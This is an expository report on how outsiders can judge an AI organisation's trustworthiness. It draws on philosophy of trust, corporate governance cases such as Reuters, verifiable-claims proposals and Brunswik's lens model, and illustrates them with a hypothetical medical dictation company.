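# How Outsiders Can Tell Whether an AI Organisation Deserves Trust

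## Trust, trustworthiness and the gap between them

An AI organisation is a company, laboratory or other body that develops artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Users, customers, regulators, investors and citizens depend on such organisations to test systems before releasing them, guard the data they collect, report accidents and keep their published promises, but mostly cannot check whether they do. Trust is an attitude outsiders have towards an organisation, while trustworthiness is a property of the organisation. An outsider can therefore trust a careless developer or suspect a careful one, possibly for years.

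An imaginary company sells hospitals a system that turns doctors' dictation into written notes. It promises to delete every recording within thirty days and to test each new version on drug names and doses before release. The company takes deletion more seriously than testing. Its engineers have automated deletion, and a separate team checks every week that no overdue recordings remain. But when a release runs late, the company cuts testing to a single afternoon.

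A hospital's purchasing manager trusts this company in both matters because it is famous and other hospitals buy from it. A patients' representative at the same hospital distrusts it in both because he has read about other technology firms that misused medical data. The manager is wrong to trust its testing, and the representative is wrong to distrust its deletion of recordings. Neither has looked at what this company does. They are also unlikely to discover their mistakes soon, because they can't see whether recordings are deleted, and a wrong dose in a note may surface months later, if at all.

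### Trusting someone to do something

There is no good answer to which of the two is right about the company overall, because trust usually concerns a particular matter. Philosophers write it as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour whom you trust to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. A minority of philosophers hold that plain "A trusts B" is more basic, and they point to friendship or an infant's trust in its mother. Few outsiders have that kind of relationship with a software supplier, so for them the question "is this company trustworthy?" is incomplete until someone specifies for whom and in what.

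Trust also differs from reliance. People rely on alarm clocks, and when a clock fails, its owner may be disappointed but has no reason to feel betrayed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance on the grounds that people who trust can be betrayed, or at least let down. On this view, a hospital relies on the dictation system and trusts the company behind it. The philosopher Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that only things with wills can be trusted, but she interpreted "will" broadly enough to include companies and government bodies.

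Katherine Hawley argues that a trusted party must have a commitment, not just be reliable. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you are relying on him, but you can trust him to feed you once he has agreed to do it. His motive does not matter in Hawley's account as long as he meets his commitment. This suits companies rather well, since they make commitments publicly but keep their motives private. The account does not cover every case, though. In a counterexample from Andrew Kirton, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sailor in the water trusts his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, and feels betrayed when they obey it. Citizens may likewise count on an AI developer to do more than it promised.

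Karen Jones's *From Trust to Trustworthiness* argues that being trustworthy takes more than keeping a commitment. The trustworthy party must treat the fact that someone is counting on it as a reason to act, and neither fear of punishment nor self-interest qualifies. Jones borrows a case from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which a merchant and an army officer make money together out of army funds. The arrangement works until the officer's posting ends, when the merchant keeps the money and denies they ever had an arrangement. Suppose, likewise, that the dictation company deletes recordings only because storage is expensive. If recordings later become valuable for training new systems, the company loses its reason to delete them. Even if the philosophers' dispute remains unsettled, an outsider should care about the company's motive because it is evidence of what the company will do when circumstances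 change.

There is some tension between trusting and checking, though it is easy to exaggerate. Someone who follows a friend's car all the way home to make sure he drives straight there is no longer trusting him to do so. But parents who lend a teenager the car and buy extra insurance still trust the teenager, and a hospital that inspects some of the company's deletion records still has to trust it about the rest.

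### What a company is like and what outsiders take it to be like

Four things need separating before anyone can say that an outsider has misjudged a company.

The organisation's objective characteristics are what it is actually like. Here, they are the deletion software, the weekly check, the habit of cutting tests short, and the people and incentives behind them. The truster is the person or body deciding whether to rely on the organisation, and the truster's standards are what the organisation would have to be like for that reliance to be safe. Actual trustworthiness is how far the characteristics meet those standards in a given matter, and perceived trustworthiness is the truster's estimate of it. Researchers often group the relevant characteristics under ability, benevolence and integrity.

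So the same company can be trustworthy to one truster and not to another. The manager wants recordings deleted within thirty days, and the company does this. Suppose the representative thinks no recording of a patient should leave the hospital at all. The company fails that standard even if it deletes every recording on time, so proof of deletion should not change his mind. Some disputes about AI companies are of this kind, and more evidence will not end them. Actual trustworthiness is still not a matter of opinion, because whether the company meets a given standard does not depend on what anyone believes.

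Nobody can observe actual trustworthiness directly. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) explains that people instead estimate it from cues, meaning any observable items they use as evidence, and this estimate is perceived trustworthiness. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) model this process in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* Some cues reflect actual trustworthiness much more closely than others. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares a university's chatbot with ChatGPT, contrasts information about a system's training data or outputs with features such as interface design, which can sway people while having little to do with the system's reliability. The result may be unwarranted trust or distrust. These works deal with AI systems, and organisations are probably harder to assess. A doctor can try out a dictation system by dictating a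 few notes and reading the results, but has no comparable way to try out the company's testing department.

### Being right and having good reason

The manager trusts the company to delete recordings, and it does. Her trust is well placed, meaning that the company is trustworthy in this matter, but her trust is justified only if she has adequate evidence that the company is trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction and notes that people are sometimes justified in trusting someone who is not trustworthy.

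Two more people in this example check on the company. An inspector compares its deletion records with what is on its servers and finds that they match. An official at the health regulator asks for the test results, receives three years of detailed figures, and confirms with several hospitals that they have noticed no errors. The official doesn't know that company staff copied many of the figures from older versions.

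| | Adequate evidence | Inadequate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **The company is trustworthy in the matter** | Well placed and justified: the inspector, on deletion | Well placed but unjustified: the manager, on deletion (the lucky truster) |
| **The company is not trustworthy in the matter** | Misplaced but justified: the official, on testing (misled despite good evidence) | Misplaced and unjustified: the manager, on testing |

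Jones describes the lucky truster, whose trust has no good reason behind it but still succeeds, in a limited sense, because the other party turns out to be trustworthy. The manager was lucky on deletion, but that luck is not worth much, because the same habit misled her on testing and will keep producing both results. The official was unlucky. Asking for detailed records and checking them with users is a sensible method, and it failed here because someone forged the records.

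Some philosophers hold that trust is justified if a generally reliable process produced it, even when the truster cannot say why the process is reliable. By that standard, the manager's trust might be justified without the manager knowing it, if famous companies do keep their deletion promises more often than obscure ones. The usual reply is that people who expose themselves to serious harm should be able to give their reasons. That seems right here, especially because most of the harm would fall on patients whom the manager never consulted.

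People also trust for reasons other than evidence of trustworthiness. Parents lend a car to an unreliable teenager hoping that being trusted will make him more reliable, and an emergency patient may trust the doctors because the alternative is panic. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasons can justify trust, but either way they are poor reasons for handing over medical recordings.

The same two questions apply to the representative's distrust. His distrust of the company over deletion is misplaced, and he has little evidence for it, since what he knows concerns other firms. Distrust is more than the absence of trust, so he could have suspended judgement instead. That would not have committed him to anything false about the company, and he could still have advised the hospital to wait.

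### Why polls do not settle the matter

The manager might defend herself by pointing to all the other hospitals that trust the company. The philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects this kind of inference in her lecture *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit* (2009). She observes that pollsters can easily establish whom people trust. In a British poll of 2007, 90% of respondents said that they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Such a poll records attitudes towards types of people. Someone who has little trust in bank managers may reasonably have a great deal in one particular bank manager because of what he knows about that manager. His judgement of that manager is based on evidence, but people can hold a general attitude without evidence, and a poll would not reveal whether they did.

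O'Neill's argument then needs only the premise that people often misplace their trust or mistrust. Professional investors entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Parents refused the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella in the mistaken belief that it was more dangerous than the disease. If both kinds of error are common, the level of trust cannot show the level of trustworthiness, and anyone who trusts because others do may be repeating their mistake. O'Neill compares inferring trustworthiness from trust to an advertisement's mistaken claim that fifty thousand buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

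In a note in *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), O'Neill later allowed an exception for consumer rankings, which she says can help in placing trust if, and only if, they come from a representative sample of people responding to a standardised product. AI companies seldom meet these conditions. Their products may change from one month to the next, and even a representative sample of doctors could report only on what doctors see, such as the quality of the notes but not the servers. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of conference papers, similarly warns that two of the field's own methods, questionnaires and observations of how far people rely on a system, leave the system's actual trustworthiness uncertain.

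O'Neill thinks measuring trustworthiness instead of trust is far harder than commentators suppose. Her main reason, beyond any shortage of data, is that the untrustworthy have to hide what they are, because false claims and empty commitments fail when people can easily detect them. A company that skimps on testing therefore has good reason to describe its tests as a thorough company would, and the better it does this, the less outsiders can learn from the description.

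This explanation fits dishonesty better than incompetence. The dictation company's managers may sincerely believe that an afternoon of testing is enough, in which case an investigator looking for a lie will not find one. Outsiders therefore need to detect incompetence as well as dishonesty.

### The sound company that stays silent

If the untrustworthy imitate the trustworthy, it matters how the trustworthy make themselves known, and Jones's account of trustworthiness covers this. In her account, B has basic trustworthiness if B is competent in some domain and would treat A's counting on B there as a compelling reason to act. B can meet both conditions without anyone knowing. Rich trustworthiness adds signalling. Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, quote Jones's 2012 definition, which requires that there be at least some domains in which A can count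 on B in this way, and that B be willing and able to signal those domains reliably to A.

Suppose the dictation company says nothing about deletion beyond one line in its contracts. It has basic trustworthiness as long as it deletes because hospitals and patients are counting on it to. If its managers are silent because they think explaining themselves to outsiders is a waste of time, they are unwilling to signal. The company is then not richly trustworthy, and Jones would say that the fault is theirs. If they would gladly publish the deletion records but cannot do so without exposing patients' details, they are willing to signal but unable to. The company is still not richly trustworthy, though nobody has done anything wrong.

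The case is harder if the company offers good evidence and the representative refuses to look at it because he has made up his mind about technology firms. Jones places the fault with the truster when prejudice keeps him from recognising someone's trustworthiness, and she calls this failure a form of disrespect, though it is doubtful that anyone can wrong a company in this way. Her definition is less clear here. If no signal would convince the representative, it is hard to say that the company is "able" to signal to him, so its rich trustworthiness towards him depends partly on his own stubbornness. The definition does make clear that signalling is always to someone. A company that briefs a regulator in confidence and tells patients nothing may therefore be richly trustworthy to the regulator but not to the patients.

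Silence harms both sides. Alfano and Huijts point out that people who would benefit from depending on a trustworthy party have to guess whom to trust or do without, while the trustworthy party forgoes the credit and resources that trust would have brought. The hospital may end up buying from a worse supplier because that supplier markets itself more effectively.

Outsiders form an impression of a company even when it says nothing. Jones argues that social expectations always signal something about what others can count on us for, whether we like it or not, and that a richly trustworthy party knows when to correct that impression. The purchasing manager has inferred from the company's famous name that its testing is thorough. On Jones's account, the company should tell her that it is not. Admitting this would not improve the testing, but it would stop her from relying on it. The company's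 managers could only admit it if they knew their testing was poor, which is why Jones also requires competence in judging one's own competence.

The hardest part of the definition to meet is "reliably". Alfano and Huijts suggest that people can signal that others can depend on them by being open about how they reason, or by asking someone the audience already trusts to vouch for them. Either would help the dictation company signal that it reliably deletes data. But a company that never deleted anything could also publicly explain its reasoning, and could probably find someone to vouch for it.

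## What makes an AI organisation trustworthy

A company can signal that it is trustworthy only if companies can be trustworthy at all. Katherine Hawley was not sure that they can, although her own account of trust, which is based on commitments, seems to fit them. In her 2017 book chapter *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, she tentatively concludes that we would lose very little by describing companies, hospitals and governments only as reliable or unreliable.

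### Trustworthy, or only reliable?

Individuals owe us reliability in only some matters, and we need the word "trustworthy" to pick those matters out. A colleague, for example, doesn't owe you lunch unless he has agreed to provide it. Hawley thinks institutions are different because we can require them to be reliable in whatever is important to us.

She adds that we can require this at least of public institutions, which makes her case weaker when applied to private AI developers. The hospital can hold the dictation company to its contract and to the law. Neither will cover everything that matters to patients, so the hospital still has reason to ask what the company would do beyond what they require.

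Hawley also has to explain why people feel betrayed when a company misleads them but not when an alarm clock fails. She thinks they should resent the individuals responsible, even if they don't know who those are. You can resent whoever wrote graffiti on your front door without knowing who did it, but you don't resent the wind for blowing litter into your garden. On this view, a company's statement is like a reading from a complicated machine. Nobody has to vouch for it personally, but we can blame the machine's designers and operators if it is wrong.

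Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts much of what Hawley says about resentment but still thinks we can distinguish trusting a group from relying on it. Someone who dislikes the drug industry's profit motive may still rely on it to produce a Covid vaccine quickly, without trusting the drug firms. For Bennett, trusting a group means having confidence in its commitments and its capacity to act on them. The group must be able to make commitments, as a company does whenever it signs a contract, and to carry them out and respond to reasons that other people give it.

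Bennett thinks confidence in an institution is more than confidence in the people who work there, because it can survive a change of staff. An organisation full of good people can also be so badly run that they can't do what they set out to do. The dictation company's testers, for example, may all be careful, but they still get only an afternoon for testing. This seems a good reason to assess the organisation as well as its members, even if Hawley is right that reliability is all we should ask of a group.

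In a doctoral thesis in philosophy, *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness*, Clark (2024) argues that a business can be trustworthy in a full sense. In Clark's account, an organisation exists when people each commit to following a shared way of making decisions in pursuit of a joint goal. Those decisions can rest on reasons that no member personally holds. For example, a teacher may privately doubt that knowledge is valuable for its own sake but still teach as though it is, because the school has decided to teach that way.

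When an organisation invites others to rely on it, it takes on an obligation to them. Clark sets three conditions for being trustworthy about such obligations. The organisation must be competent to meet them, must be disposed to meet them even when it has no other reason to, and must not invite reliance that it cannot honour. Clark says London's Metropolitan Police failed the third condition when it publicised a strategy against violence towards women and girls without funding it adequately, while its domestic abuse investigators had unmanageable caseloads. An AI developer that promises to examine every reported fault but employs only two people to do it makes the same mistake, even if nobody lied.

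Clark gives a "qualified yes" to the question of whether businesses can be trustworthy, with the qualification being about money. A business needs a surplus to survive, so its staff may fall into the habit of considering only financial reasons. Near bankruptcy, those reasons may overwhelm all others, and some businesses have profit as their only goal from the start. Clark argues that none of this is inevitable, but expects that large and powerful businesses, whose trustworthiness matters most, are unlikely to be trustworthy. The thesis doesn't establish how often businesses go wrong in these ways, so this is an expectation rather than a finding. Clark makes a good case that an AI company can be trustworthy, but gives outsiders no reason to presume that a particular company is.

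### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Clark's conditions are too general for a hospital to know what to look for. The grouping into ability, benevolence and integrity from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is more practical. *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* (Singh and Mayer) restates ability as how proficient the other party is at the task, benevolence as how far it seeks the truster's good, and integrity as how consistently it follows values the truster finds acceptable.

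The model treats all three as the truster's perceptions, so in this report's terms it describes perceived trustworthiness. It was intended to apply to organisations as well as individuals. That doesn't answer Hawley, because people can perceive benevolence in something that has none. But each dimension corresponds to things an AI developer really does or lacks, and an outsider needs to know about those things.

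Ability includes the different kinds of technical skill an AI developer needs. The dictation company may be excellent at turning speech into text but poor at noticing when the text is wrong. Ability also includes security, since a company that wants to protect recordings may still be unable to keep intruders out.

A less obvious part of ability is finding out what is going wrong. Clark holds that an organisation is aware of a problem only if some internal route can bring the problem to its attention. A clerk who may enter only financial figures has no way to report a worry about patients. A company that sends all information through one chief executive will miss things because no single person can consider it all. Internal whistleblowing is one way around such blockages. How a company treats dissent therefore affects its competence as well as its fairness to staff, because managers who punish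 bad news will stop receiving it.

Benevolence is harder to apply to a company with thousands of customers it has never met. Singh and Mayer define it as caring about the truster and people like the truster, a definition borrowed from research on trust in the American federal government. Outsiders can start with an AI developer's incentives and ownership, such as whether it earns more by keeping recordings than by deleting them, and whether its owners want their money back in two years or in twenty. Good incentives are not the same as benevolence, however, because they can change. A company that deletes recordings only to save on storage could start keeping them if storage became cheaper.

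Integrity depends on who can stop a release, as well as on the accuracy of public statements. A company that claims to put safety before speed needs someone with the power to stop a release when the two conflict. If the sales director can overrule the head of testing, the company has no means of putting safety first.

An organisation can be benevolent towards someone and still lack integrity. Singh and Mayer imagine a bank whose AI system favours married applicants for mortgages. A married couple who object to such discrimination may find the bank benevolent towards them but lacking in integrity. Suppose the dictation company likewise tests its system thoroughly on the vocabulary of large hospitals, its best customers, but barely on that of small clinics. A large hospital's purchasing manager has reason to be pleased with how the company treats her, but also to wonder how it would treat her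 if she spent less.

### What the Reuters documents could show

Some companies try to protect their integrity from their own investors by writing it into their constitutions. Clark gives the example of Reuters, a news agency that needed investors' money, but investors' influence could have destroyed the unbiased reporting its customers relied on. An AI developer that raises large sums while promising caution is in a similar position.

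In 1941 Reuters was short of funds, and its shareholders required anyone who bought in to agree that no single interest or faction would dominate it and that nothing would interfere with its integrity, independence or freedom from bias. When Reuters went public in 1984, it gave a separate body, the Reuters Founders Share Company, special voting rights that let it limit any one shareholder to 15% of the company and veto changes to Reuters' constitution.

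Anyone who read these documents could learn that the cap and the veto existed, who held the veto, and that investors had agreed to both, but not whether the trustees would enforce the cap against a buyer Reuters badly needed. In 2008 Reuters, again under financial pressure, merged with the Thomson Corporation. The Thomson family's holding company owned most of Thomson, so the trustees changed the constitution to let a single owner exceed 15%. The chair of the Founders Share Company believed that the future of Reuters mattered more than its principles.

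The rules still had some effect. Unions representing Reuters staff invoked them against the merger, and the merged company had to adopt a modified version and require new investors to accept it. Later, it sold 55% of its financial data business to the private equity firm Blackstone, in a deal that guaranteed the news business $325 million a year. The data business, renamed Refinitiv, was apparently not bound by the principles. It removed Reuters stories from its terminals, including some about the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Clark does not claim to know whether the principles worked overall, and this history is compatible with either answer. Without the merger, Reuters might have failed and stopped reporting altogether.

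An AI developer might have trustees or a safety board with the power to block a release. Its documents can show who appoints the members, what they may veto and who can dismiss them. The rules for amending those powers deserve particular attention, because at Reuters the people responsible for enforcing the ownership cap were also able to lift it. An outsider also has to judge how the members would behave if the company's survival seemed to depend on a release they thought unsafe.

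### Characteristics that show only under pressure

The trustees' willingness to enforce the cap is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Just as a glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, a company may be ready to abandon its testing policy long before it has a reason to. Its accounts and staff list describe the present, but people deciding whether to trust it mostly need to know what it would do later, perhaps with a competitor about to launch and investors losing patience.

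An organisation's past conduct is weaker evidence than it seems if the organisation has never been under pressure to act differently. Suppose the dictation company had completed full tests before ten releases, none of them urgent. A company that always tests properly would have that record, but so would one that tests properly only when it has time. Bennett recalls the story that Immanuel Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his daily routine without knowing the reasons for it. This worked as long as he kept to the routine. A hospital that relies on the ten good releases without knowing why the company tested them is in the same position as the neighbours, though a mistake would be more serious for the hospital.

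Leaders also change, but Clark suggests that an organisation can make its values last by having each new member accept its principles as a condition of joining. This gives staff something to appeal to if a new chief executive wants to cut testing, as Reuters' principles did for its unions. But people who accept a principle can still break it or interpret it loosely. Clark also holds that a business should sometimes close rather than let down those who trust it. Very few companies will have faced that choice, so outsiders will seldom have seen how a company's managers would make it.

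### Replacing a slogan with claims

Even if the most important characteristics are dispositions, it may still be useful to ask companies for evidence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by researchers from AI companies, universities and other institutions, observes that air passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, laws, norms and institutions that surround flying, not because of its publicity about safety. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but outsiders often found it hard to tell whether the organisations followed them.

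Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which they define as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments. This is a looser standard than mathematical proof, because the evidence may only make a claim more or less probable.

They describe three families of mechanisms for supporting such claims:

- **Institutions** affect people's incentives and make their behaviour easier to see. Examples are independent audits, "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses, rewards for reporting flaws, and shared information about accidents.
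- **Software** provides evidence about a particular system. Developers can keep records of how they built and deployed it, study how it reaches its outputs, and use training methods that protect personal data.
- **Hardware** concerns the computers themselves. Secure chips can support claims about privacy, and precise measurement can show how much computing power a project used. The group also wanted governments to fund computing power for academics, who could then check companies' claims for themselves.

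They consider the institutional mechanisms fundamental because people are ultimately responsible for how AI is developed.

Suppose the dictation company's website says "We take safety seriously". The discovery that it tests for one afternoon would not refute this, since the managers could reply that it was a serious afternoon. The company could instead make three claims:

1. Before every release in the past two years, staff tested the new version for at least five working days on a published list of 2,000 drug names and doses, and recorded every error.
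2. The head of testing can stop any release, and only a recorded vote of the board can overrule her.
3. Any employee can report a safety concern directly to a board member, and the company has answered every such report in writing within fourteen days.

An inspector now knows what to ask for. A missing test log would count against the claim about testing. A release that went ahead without a vote, despite an objection from the head of testing, would refute the claim about her powers. A single unanswered report would refute the claim about staff concerns.

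But the claims leave out much of what the slogan was supposed to convey. "Seriously" describes an attitude, and a company that has it will look for dangers nobody has listed and act on them at its own expense. The dictation company could satisfy all three claims with an outdated list of drugs, a head of testing chosen because she never objects, and courteous replies that change nothing. It could add claims about how it updates the list and appoints the head of testing, but these would leave gaps too. It might also concentrate on what it has promised to document and neglect the rest.

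Brundage and colleagues, citing revelations about engineering and management at Boeing, say that employees can help identify unsafe practices if they know what their organisation is doing, feel comfortable raising concerns, and have managers who take those concerns seriously. Outsiders can't tell from a log of reports and replies whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns, because an empty log could mean either that the company has no problems or that its staff are afraid to report them.

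Brundage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that not all important claims can be verified, and that governments and standards bodies must still align developers' incentives with the public interest. They also deliberately define "trustworthy" narrowly, as describing a developer that routinely provides sufficient evidence for its claims. The dictation company could meet that definition by proving all its claims about deletion and making none about testing. The researchers recognise that a developer's values, its engagement with the people it affects, and the recourse it offers them matter too.

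The slogan is still worth having. Brundage and colleagues point out that even a vague and poorly enforced code of ethics sets out criteria that a developer accepts others may judge it by. If the company's three claims all prove true but it still ignores an obvious danger, the hospital can fairly reply that the company is not taking safety seriously.

### How much of this outsiders can see

Bennett describes three ways to find out whether a factory is polluting the local water. Residents can accept the company's public statements, read the evidence it has given the regulator, or test the waste water themselves. Only the third way avoids depending on what the company chose to tell or show them. An AI developer's customers can test its product in a similar way. For example, users of a medical dictation tool can dictate difficult drug names and read the resulting notes. But they cannot directly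 test the developer's incentives or how it treats dissent.

Experts with access to internal records and staff can see much more, though they also have to infer what the company will do next. In the table below, every characteristic has an entry in the last column, even technical skill, which is the easiest to observe. The division assumes a truster with no special powers. For a regulator who can demand documents, some items could move from the experts' column to the first.

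| Characteristic | Directly observable | Observable through experts with access | Known only by inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical skill** | How well the released product performs | How the company finds and corrects faults before release | Whether it would recognise an unfamiliar danger |
| **Security** | Breaches that have become public | Whether its defences withstand the attacks the experts try | Whether they would withstand a more determined attacker |
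| **Incentives and ownership** | Legal form, prices and any owners it names | Bonus schemes, contracts and investors' special rights | Whether managers would accept a loss to protect outsiders |
| **Power to stop a release** | Published rules about who decides | Minutes showing who has used the power and who overruled them | Whether anyone would use it if the company's survival were at stake |
| **Treatment of dissent** | Published policies and what former staff say openly | Internal reports, the replies to them and confidential interviews | Whether staff would speak up under new managers |
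| **Accuracy of public statements** | Contradictions between statements, or with visible facts | Whether statements match internal records | Whether the company would publish the next piece of bad news |
| **Concern for people affected** | The help and compensation it offers them | Whether decision-makers discussed harm to them | Whether the concern would outlast the incentive to show it |

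## How observers infer trustworthiness from evidence

Outsiders have to infer most of what they want to know about an AI company from cues such as a published report, a well-known name or a short trial of its product. Two people can look at the same cues and reach opposite conclusions, and neither may ever find out who was right. Psychologists have studied this kind of inference since around 1930, mostly by asking people to judge objects or one another. Their work helps explain where judgements about companies go wrong, though companies, unlike most objects, try to influence how they are judged.

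### Four steps from company to judgement

Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model describes how people judge AI systems. It draws on psychologist David Funder's 1995 account of what it takes to judge another person's character accurately. A cue helps only if it is relevant and available, and if the observer detects and utilises it, which means interpreting it correctly and giving it the right weight. Relevance and availability depend on the system, while detection and utilisation depend on the observer.

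Suppose the dictation company publishes a safety report with each new version of its product. The hospital's purchasing manager wants to use it to find out whether the company tests drug names and doses properly. Her attempt can fail at any of the four steps.

A cue is relevant to the extent that it varies with actual trustworthiness. The company's report might give only the share of all words the system transcribed correctly. Doses make up a small part of what doctors dictate, so a system could get 99% of words right and still regularly turn fifteen milligrams into fifty. The figure would be accurate but almost useless to her. Schlicker and colleagues give brand popularity as an example of a weak cue. A human-like manner may have no connection with quality, because designers can give it to any system.

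The second possible failure is that the evidence is unavailable. The company may have measured dose errors carefully but kept the figures in an internal version of the report. The manager can't use them because she has only the public version.

The figures may also be public but easy to miss, for example if they are in an appendix behind a faint link and the manager has six other suppliers to assess by Friday. This is a failure of detection, and Schlicker and colleagues list time pressure, mood and poor screen design among its possible causes. What people look for also depends on their standards. The patients' representative, who cares most about recordings, might study the pages on deletion and skip the ones on doses.

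Finally, the manager may find the appendix and misuse it. She reads that the system got 2% of doses wrong in a test of 2,000. She then dictates ten doses herself, sees ten correct results and decides the problem can't be serious. But a system that gets 2% of doses wrong would still pass her trial about 82% of the time. Schlicker and colleagues cite research suggesting that laypeople tend to give a few experiences of their own more weight than large-scale tests.

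Whether the manager is to blame depends on where the failure occurred. If the company withheld the dose figures, she may be in the same position as the health official who was misled by forged test results. Schlicker and colleagues would call her assessment justified but inaccurate, and would look for ways to make better cues available. However, they define a justified assessment as one that makes appropriate use of the available and detected cues. Taken literally, this also excuses a manager who never opened the appendix, which seems too generous when patients would suffer from her mistake.

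The model is conceptual, and Schlicker and colleagues offer no data to test it. They also concede that people may not know which cues they used. We have to go back to the older theory they built on to find measurements.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared cues to a lens through which people perceive things they can't observe directly. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to his colleague Fritz Heider, who sketched it in his notebooks but had little interest in experiments. Brunswik turned it into something psychologists could measure.

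*Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the heights of skyscrapers. The true height is the criterion. The tourist's cues include the number of floors and the apparent height of nearby buildings. A cue's ecological validity is how strongly it correlates with the criterion, and its utilisation is how much weight the tourist gives it. The tourist's achievement is the correlation between guesses and true heights over many buildings. A correlation of 1 means that the guesses rise in a straight line with the true heights, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation.

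In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied the model to professional judgement. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard intelligence test. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the psychologists' median achievement was 0.47, so their estimates were informative but contained a lot of error.

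Later researchers worked out how to divide achievement into parts. Imagine an observer who rates fifty AI companies on the quality of their testing, using the same set of cues for each. An inspector then visits all fifty and gives each a score. A statistician fits two formulas, each a weighted sum of the cues. One predicts the inspector's scores and the other predicts the observer's ratings. The lens model equation connects them:

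*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √[(1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²)]

- *r*ₐ is achievement, the correlation between the observer's ratings and the inspector's scores.
- *R*ₑ is predictability, or how well the cues predict the inspector's scores when the formula gives them their best weights. If careful and careless companies display the same cues, it is close to zero.
- *R*ₛ is consistency, or how well a single set of weights reproduces the observer's ratings. It falls if she rates two companies with identical cues differently because she saw one on Monday and the other on Friday.
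- *G* is matching, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if she gives the most weight to the cues that deserve it.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the observer has noticed something real that neither formula includes, such as a cue nobody recorded or a telling combination of cues.

*C* is usually small. If it is zero, achievement equals matching times predictability times consistency, so a low value for any of them limits achievement. Even an observer with perfect matching and consistency can't do better than *R*ₑ. If the cues that AI companies display predict their testing with a correlation of only 0.4, this observer's achievement can't exceed 0.4, however carefully they read the same reports.

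The terms correspond roughly to the four steps. Irrelevant or unavailable cues keep predictability low, while poor detection and utilisation reduce matching and consistency.

### How well people do

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combines results from 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgements. Average achievement was 0.55. Predictability averaged 0.79, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and *C* 0.05. Putting these averages into the equation gives about 0.53, close to the observed 0.55, although an average of products need not equal the product of the averages. On average, predictability, matching and consistency each fell moderately short of 1, and multiplying them together removed nearly half of the possible achievement.

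Karelaia and Hogarth also found that matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but 0.71 in tasks with more, so collecting more documents may make a hospital manager worse at weighting the evidence about a supplier. They estimated that a formula based on a judge's own past ratings would achieve 0.64 on average in place of the judge, because it would apply the judge's weights consistently. A manager who wrote down her own criteria and applied them identically to every supplier would therefore probably do a little better than one who judged each supplier afresh. In the learning studies, the feedback that helped people most was information about how the cues actually related to the criterion.

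These averages come from tasks in which researchers knew the right answer and, in many cases, also gave the judges the cues. The closest comparisons for AI companies are studies in which professionals judged other firms. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists several. In one, 43 bank loan officers judged from five cues whether each of 60 large corporations went bankrupt, and their judgements correlated 0.51 with what happened. In another, 38 professional security analysts predicted the returns on securities, and the correlation was 0.12. Experience in a field evidently does not guarantee useful judgements. Bankruptcies and returns also become public, whereas a company's willingness to cut its testing short may never become known. That makes it hard to measure how well anyone judges AI companies, and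 hard for the judges to improve.

Scholten and colleagues object that the equation does not describe how people learn. It fits one set of weights to many judgements, although people change their weights as they gain experience. In laboratory tasks, people who know little about their surroundings tend to begin with the cues that stand out rather than the most valid ones. They improve because they get feedback, as the tourist does when the guide reveals each building's true height after each guess. A purchasing manager may choose a dictation supplier once in five years and never hear about most of the wrong doses, so she may well remain a beginner at this judgement throughout her career.

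People may not weigh and add cues at all. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed that someone choosing between two options may check the best cue first and stop as soon as it favours one of them. A manager might therefore choose the more famous supplier without opening either safety report. Scholten and colleagues reply that, in experiments, most people followed this rule only under strongly constrained conditions, such as when looking up each cue had a cost. Researching companies also has such costs, so the rule may describe a busy manager better than it describes most people in a laboratory.

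### When the company chooses the cues

The lens model works well for judgements such as estimating a skyscraper's height from its rows of windows, because the relation between cues and criterion doesn't depend on who is looking, and nobody adds fake windows to mislead observers. AI systems are a little different, since their makers can shape the cues. Schlicker and colleagues mention the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case of deliberate deception, but they discuss it as a problem with judgements that one observer passes on to another. When the object of trust is the company itself, the company produces much of the evidence, and this affects all four steps.

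How well a cue indicates trustworthiness can change once people rely on it. Suppose a researcher finds that companies with long safety reports test their products more thoroughly. If hospitals then begin to favour suppliers with long reports, careless companies will write longer ones, and report length will become a weaker sign of thorough testing.

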